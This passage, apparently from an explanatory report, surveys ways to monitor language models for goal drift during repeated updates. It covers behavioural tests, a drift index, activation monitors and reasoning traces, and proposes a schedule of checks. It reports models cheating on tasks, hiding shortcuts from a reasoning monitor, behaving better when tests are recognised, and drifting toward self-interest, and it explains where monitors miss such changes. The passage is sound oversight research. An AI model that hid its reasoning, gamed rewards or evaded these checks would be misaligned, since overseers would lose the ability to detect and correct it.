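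The instrument also distinguished a loss of restraint from a change of motive. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 points with reasoning off, but the model did not become more self-interested. Training on harmful advice affected both refusals and self-interest. An average over many kinds of behaviour can hide such differences. In a preliminary run, the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points, while the overall score across seven dimensions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

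Kaplan used small models and caused the drift deliberately. The questions also measure what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. After they trained it to behave well in chat, it passed tests in chat format but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. The models drifted no less on the most test-like questions than on the others. This is reassuring about these models, but not about a model that hides its motives on purpose.

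### An index built from several signals

Combining signals might seem safer than relying on one. In March 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a Goal Drift Index that adds up four differences between a model's original answer and its current one:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

"Distribution" is the statistical spread of recent answers, and "structure" covers features such as length and lists. The researchers set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using 18 tasks.

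Despite its name, the index compares texts, not goals. Suppose a model starts to answer in long bulleted lists but gives the same advice. With made-up scores of 0.2 for meaning, 0.5 for distribution, 1 for structure and 0.6 for vocabulary, the index is 0.50, which sets off the alarm. Now suppose "I would accept being shut down" becomes "I would not accept being shut down". The two sentences have the same format and nearly all the same words, and a program that compares meanings numerically may rate them as similar. If all four scores are 0.1, the index is only 0.10.

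Sahoo and colleagues tested the index while Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 programming, mathematics and factual questions. The revisions came from new prompts, so the weights never changed, and none of the models had a known change of motive for the index to detect. On the factual questions, the index averaged 0.35, well below the threshold. Separate checks for specific faults were more informative than the index, finding 170 violations on those questions, including 91 fabrications.

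The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its count of 173 out of 189 matches the second figure. The index may be useful as an easily computed sign that a model's writing has changed. The paper measures drift from the original model rather than from the previous version, and that part of the design is worth copying.

### Reading internal directions

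A monitor can also read the activations directly. Researchers find a direction for a trait in much the same way as they make a steering vector, but they take a measurement along it instead of adding it. Let *u* be the direction, with length 1, and let *h*_old and *h*_new be the average activations on a fixed set of prompts before and after an update. The reading is

*s* = *u*·(*h*_new − *h*_old).

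If *u* is (1, 0, 0), a shift of (2, 1, 0) gives a reading of 2, but a larger shift of (0, 5, 3) gives 0. The monitor cannot detect any change at right angles to all the directions its designers chose.

Within that limit, such monitors do fairly well. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks seven traits together. According to Kaplan, they built it on four kinds of training data, and it distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three other kinds. It detected drift at about the point in training when the answers became measurably misaligned, so it gave no earlier warning than good behavioural tests would have, but it can work with far fewer prompts.

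Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart a model's activations were for examples with and without a trait, then compared changes in that distance with changes in behaviour. The correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, so the internal change accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the variation in behaviour. Some correlations were negative, so a developer needs behavioural tests to learn whether a shift in a given direction is good or bad.

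Kaplan used the code from Nghiem and colleagues for the last column of the table above. The internal reading rose steadily even where reasoning kept the drift from showing in the answers. But harmless training also moved it. Correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and this shift was about twice the further shift from harmful content. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed some readings by about a fifth of the full shift. A high reading is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on similar but harmless data.

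A low reading can also mislead, especially after an attempted repair. If a developer removes the direction *u* from the activations, the reading is zero by construction, however the model behaves. Drake and Eberstadt removed a model's own persona direction after training on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, but a monitor on that direction would have shown nothing. In Nadaf's experiments, the persona re-formed inside the subspace that a weight edit was supposed to have cleared. After such a repair, the developer should extract the direction again from the altered model and repeat the behavioural tests.

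Nghiem and colleagues warn that their monitor needs frequently saved versions of a model and must be calibrated separately for each model. They did not test it on hidden backdoors or on models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### The system's own account

Kaplan advises against simply asking a model whether it has changed, because the weights that may have changed also produce the answer. The neurological cases suggest a further problem, which is that moral knowledge can survive a change in motives. The Virginia schoolteacher knew that his conduct was wrong, so a questionnaire about right and wrong would not have revealed the change. Likewise, a language model may stop being honest and still describe honesty accurately.

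But the schoolteacher also gave his doctors a useful warning when he told them he was afraid he would rape his landlady. He was predicting his own behaviour, not stating his values. Such predictions depend on the person's insight and candour. The two men described by Mendez and colleagues denied any sexual interest or intent, and the doctors learned the truth from the men's families. A tester can also ask a model to predict its behaviour, but should then test the predictions by putting the model in the situations they describe.

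A model's written reasoning is often more revealing than its answers to an interviewer, because the model writes it to do the task. Training can make this reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

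A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end:

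| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less. Kaplan reports that Baker and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 when they deliberately penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving in its reasoning.

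Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence should therefore keep it out of the reward. Even then, it may become less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### A schedule of checks

No single signal is good enough, but they fail in different ways and their costs differ greatly. For a model that changes every few hours, as Cursor's Composer does, a workable schedule might be:

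| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before the first update | Save the weights and any stored notes. Run every test twice on the unchanged model. |
| After every update | Compare the weights and internal readings with the saved version. Ask a short set of test questions, with reasoning on and off. |
| Every week | Run the full tests, including subjects outside the training data and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. |
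| After an alarm | Repeat the test with new questions. If the change is still there, restore a saved version. |

The two runs at the start show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. They also provide a fixed baseline, which is important for detecting slow drift. Suppose a model becomes 0.1 points more self-interested with each release, and the test can detect a change of 3 points. Comparing each release with the previous one will probably never reveal the trend, but comparing each with the original should reveal it after about 30 releases, or just over six days if there is a release every five hours. Sahoo and colleagues concede that a baseline cannot help if the original model was already misaligned, so the developer has to judge the original on its merits first.

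Tests outside the trained subject are necessary because emergent misalignment appears there. A coding model that has picked up a bad persona may still do well on every coding test. The agent tasks should let the model act, for example by giving it a chance to take more access than it needs, because a model's conduct can differ from the values it states.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a single test repeated after each of 1,000 releases will give about 50 false alarms even if nothing changes. Requiring a second, independent test to agree cuts this to two or three. However, a real drift that each test detects 80% of the time will trigger both only 64% of the time. That is probably acceptable if the drift persists, because the next release offers another chance to catch it.

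After a confirmed alarm, the developer will want to know which data caused the change. Kaplan recommends training the model twice, with and without the suspect data, and comparing the results. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Restoring a saved version is safer than trying to edit the fault out, because it brings back the exact weights that passed the tests. But the model loses whatever it has learned since, and if the reward caused the drift, it will return once training resumes. The previous day's version is unlikely to be old enough. In the example of slow drift, the model had already moved about 2.5 points by the day before the alarm, so the developer needs to keep versions going back to the beginning.
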